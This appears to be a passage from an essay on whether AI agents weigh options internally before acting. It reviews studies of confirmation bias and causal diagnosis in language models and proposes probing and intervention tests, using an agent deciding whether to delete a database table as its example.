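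So the rat is better off than an animal that has to fall ill many times before it learns, but it has no way to find out that its aversion is a mistake. It may not meet the first requirement either, because the food is in front of it and it needn't hold any option in mind. The creatures in Dennett's sketch might do slightly better if they could call up several options before a feeling made them pick one, but they still wouldn't be working out where any option led.

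Dennett thinks people often judge ideas this way too. Some scientists reject any hypothesis that hints at purpose in nature before examining it, because they dislike how it sounds. He suggests that creative thinkers learn to tolerate such a reaction long enough to test the idea. The first requirement is therefore more demanding than it looks, because an agent has to keep considering a candidate that seems bad until it has worked out whether it is bad.

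### Do AI agents look for evidence against their guesses?

The third requirement also needs qualifying, because an assessment that would approve any candidate isn't a test. In a 1960 study, the psychologist Peter Wason told people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 followed a hidden rule, and asked them to discover it by proposing other sets of three numbers. Many guessed something like "even numbers going up by two" and tried 8, 10, 12. The rule was only that the numbers increased, so any set that fitted their guess got a yes. To learn that the guess was too narrow, they had to try a set that broke it, such as 1, 2, 3.

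Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to Falsify*, gave similar puzzles to eleven language models, counting a model twice if they ran it both with and without written reasoning. Before each test, the model had to state its current guess, so the researchers could check whether the numbers it proposed fitted that guess. All eleven favoured confirming tests, making between one and seven tests that could go against the guess for every ten confirming ones. Wason's participants made about eighteen per ten if their first announced rule was correct, but only two or three if it was wrong.

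The best of these models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, found the rule in 73 per cent of games and made nearly seven disconfirming tests for every ten confirming ones. Among models that wrote out their reasoning, instructions that encouraged them to consider opposites raised the average success rate from 42 to 56 per cent. Success also depended on other things besides seeking counterevidence. Qwen3-32B made far fewer disconfirming tests when it wrote out its reasoning than when it didn't, but it succeeded more often (41 per cent against 33).

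Some later models behave quite differently. *FALSIFYBENCH* (Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi, 2026) replaced the numbers with words, partly because language models have probably read about Wason's puzzle. A model might see the names of three vertebrates when the hidden category was animals. The most successful of 12 models, GPT-5.2-Chat, solved 75 per cent of the games, and only 27 per cent of its tests were confirming. For models without extended reasoning, between 66 and 82 per cent of each model's tests were confirming, and the best of them solved 41 per cent of the games.

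A confirming test isn't always a mistake, because it can refute a guess that is too broad. Joshua Klayman and Young-Won Ha showed this in a 1987 analysis, which Bertolazzi and colleagues cite. Someone who thinks that any three numbers will do can try 6, 4, 2, which fits the guess. They would learn that order matters when the answer is "no". In both studies the guess was usually too narrow, so the number of disconfirming tests was a fair measure there, though it wouldn't be in every task.

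### Finding the evidence and missing what it means

An agent can also run the right experiment and learn nothing from it. In *Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause*, Gogleva, Charman and colleagues (2026) built 60 artificial organisms, each with 20 invented genes, three external signals and three visible traits. They hid one fault in each organism, such as a gene stuck at high activity. Seven language models could raise, lower or block genes and observe how the traits changed. Each model then had to name the fault before proposing a treatment.

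Treatment was much easier than diagnosis. Claude Opus 4.6 restored all 20 organisms of medium difficulty to health but identified the fault in only 11. A change further along the network can cancel out a fault without revealing where it is. Judging the agent only by whether the organism recovered would have credited it with understanding it often lacked.

Because the researchers knew how each organism worked, they could calculate which experiments would separate the true fault from a rival explanation. The models chose such experiments 24.1 per cent of the time, compared with 19.2 per cent for random selection. Even so, in 91 per cent of sessions on organisms where the evidence could settle the question, the model ran at least one such experiment before its diagnosis. Only 30 per cent of those sessions ended with the right answer. In one of them, three experiments in a row favoured the true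 fault over a gene called G008, but the model ran 14 more and then blamed G008.

To find out what was going wrong, Gogleva and colleagues gave all seven models the same records of past investigations. When the models were also told the two competing causes and what result to expect from every experiment under each cause, they chose the right cause in 88 to 100 per cent of cases. When they were told only the causes, accuracy fell to between 51 and 74 per cent, where guessing would get about half right. The models could find the decisive result in a long record and draw the right conclusion from it, but they had trouble working out what each cause would lead to, which is the second requirement.

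This is the studies' most useful finding about internal testing, because the prediction has to happen inside the agent or in its written reasoning. The other results mainly concern experiments that an agent performs in its environment, as a Skinnerian creature might. The researchers didn't look inside the models, though, so they can't say how a model found the right cause when it did. All seven models are also older than today's strongest.

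Newer agents are much better at discovering rules. *DiG-bench* (Battleday, Sandbrink and colleagues, 2026) contains 70 text games that do not state their rules or goal, and Claude Opus 5 won 50 of them. *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (Liu, Warrier and colleagues, 2026) examined the written records of agents that had succeeded at another set of games without instructions. These agents had adopted 593 false beliefs about how the games worked and later corrected 451 of them. These counts exclude agents that failed. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) analysed agents' records from scientific tasks and found that a refuted belief led to a revision in only 26 per cent of the records.

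None of this shows what an agent tests before it acts. As Liu and colleagues point out, a player who keeps pushing an object might be experimenting, carrying out a solution or persisting in a mistake. Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) had the same difficulty with human players in *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries*. People often reset a game and then repeated nearly the same actions. The researchers suspect that these were controlled experiments, but say that only a study that intervened on the players' behaviour could establish this.

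An agent that runs fewer experiments may even be doing more internal testing. Gemini 3.1 Pro won 18 of Battleday and colleagues' games without the rules and 69 with them, and once it had the rules it almost stopped using the practice area. It may have been trying out moves internally, or most of the games may have been easy enough to play without comparing moves at all. We can't tell which from a record of its actions.

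### What would justify the credit?

A toddler who pushes a toy car along the floor and makes engine noises may be pretending that it is a real car, or may have learned that this is what people do with toy cars. Leslie used examples like this to argue that the same behaviour can come from different internal states. The same problem arises when the agent that might delete an old database table leaves it alone without explaining why. If its developers say that it considered deleting the table, predicted that the orders page would break, and decided against it, they need evidence for each part of that claim.

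**Holding the candidate.** Behaviour can show that the agent can keep a supposition separate from its beliefs. The developers could ask it to suppose that the table has been deleted, ask which pages would still work, and then ask how many tables the database actually contains. The last answer should still include the supposedly deleted table. But this shows only what the agent can do when asked. To show that it considered deletion on this occasion, they would need a probe that detects the option in its internal activity, and an intervention to rule out an association that has no effect on its reasoning. If they replaced the representation of deleting the table with one of renaming it, the agent should then predict the effects of renaming, much as Haiku prepared for a different rhyme when researchers inserted "green".

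**Deriving consequences.** Behaviour can supply a good deal of the evidence here. The developers could tell the agent that the orders page now uses a different table. If it deletes the old table at the first opportunity, and also changes its other choices that depend on this fact, it probably isn't relying on a stored response, unlike the agent with a fixed move for each room. They would have to try many unfamiliar facts to rule out a simple rule of thumb. Even then, they wouldn't know whether the agent drew its conclusion as soon as it read the news or only when it considered the deletion. To find out, they could intervene at different moments to alter its internal representation of which page uses which table, and see when this changed the predicted result.

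**Assessing them.** The developers can change the agent's aim while keeping the facts the same. If the company plans to close the orders page tonight, breaking it tomorrow no longer matters, and the agent should be willing to delete the table. If it still refuses, it may be avoiding anything it associates with breakage, like the rat with the sweetened water. The new aim should be unfamiliar, so that the agent has no trained response to it. It would also help to find an internal state that registers how good or bad each predicted result is. Failing to find one wouldn't rule out assessment, because an agent might reject options through competition between them, as the Sokoban network seems to.

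**Using the assessment.** An agent can notice a problem and fail to act on it. *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026) tested this by withdrawing or reversing the evidence behind the expected answers to scientific questions. Some agents reported that the remaining data didn't support an answer, then gave the expected one anyway. When the evidence was reversed, only 61 per cent of runs followed it. Researchers can detect this failure from behaviour alone when the evidence is in a file they can edit. If the agent has made its prediction internally, they have to edit that prediction.

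In the database example, the agent should delete the table once the developers have changed its prediction to "nothing breaks". An equally large change to an unrelated prediction shouldn't make it delete the table. The developers should also make a harmless deletion look harmful and check that the agent holds back. If the agent leaves the old table alone whatever it predicts, the prediction didn't affect its decision, however accurate it was.
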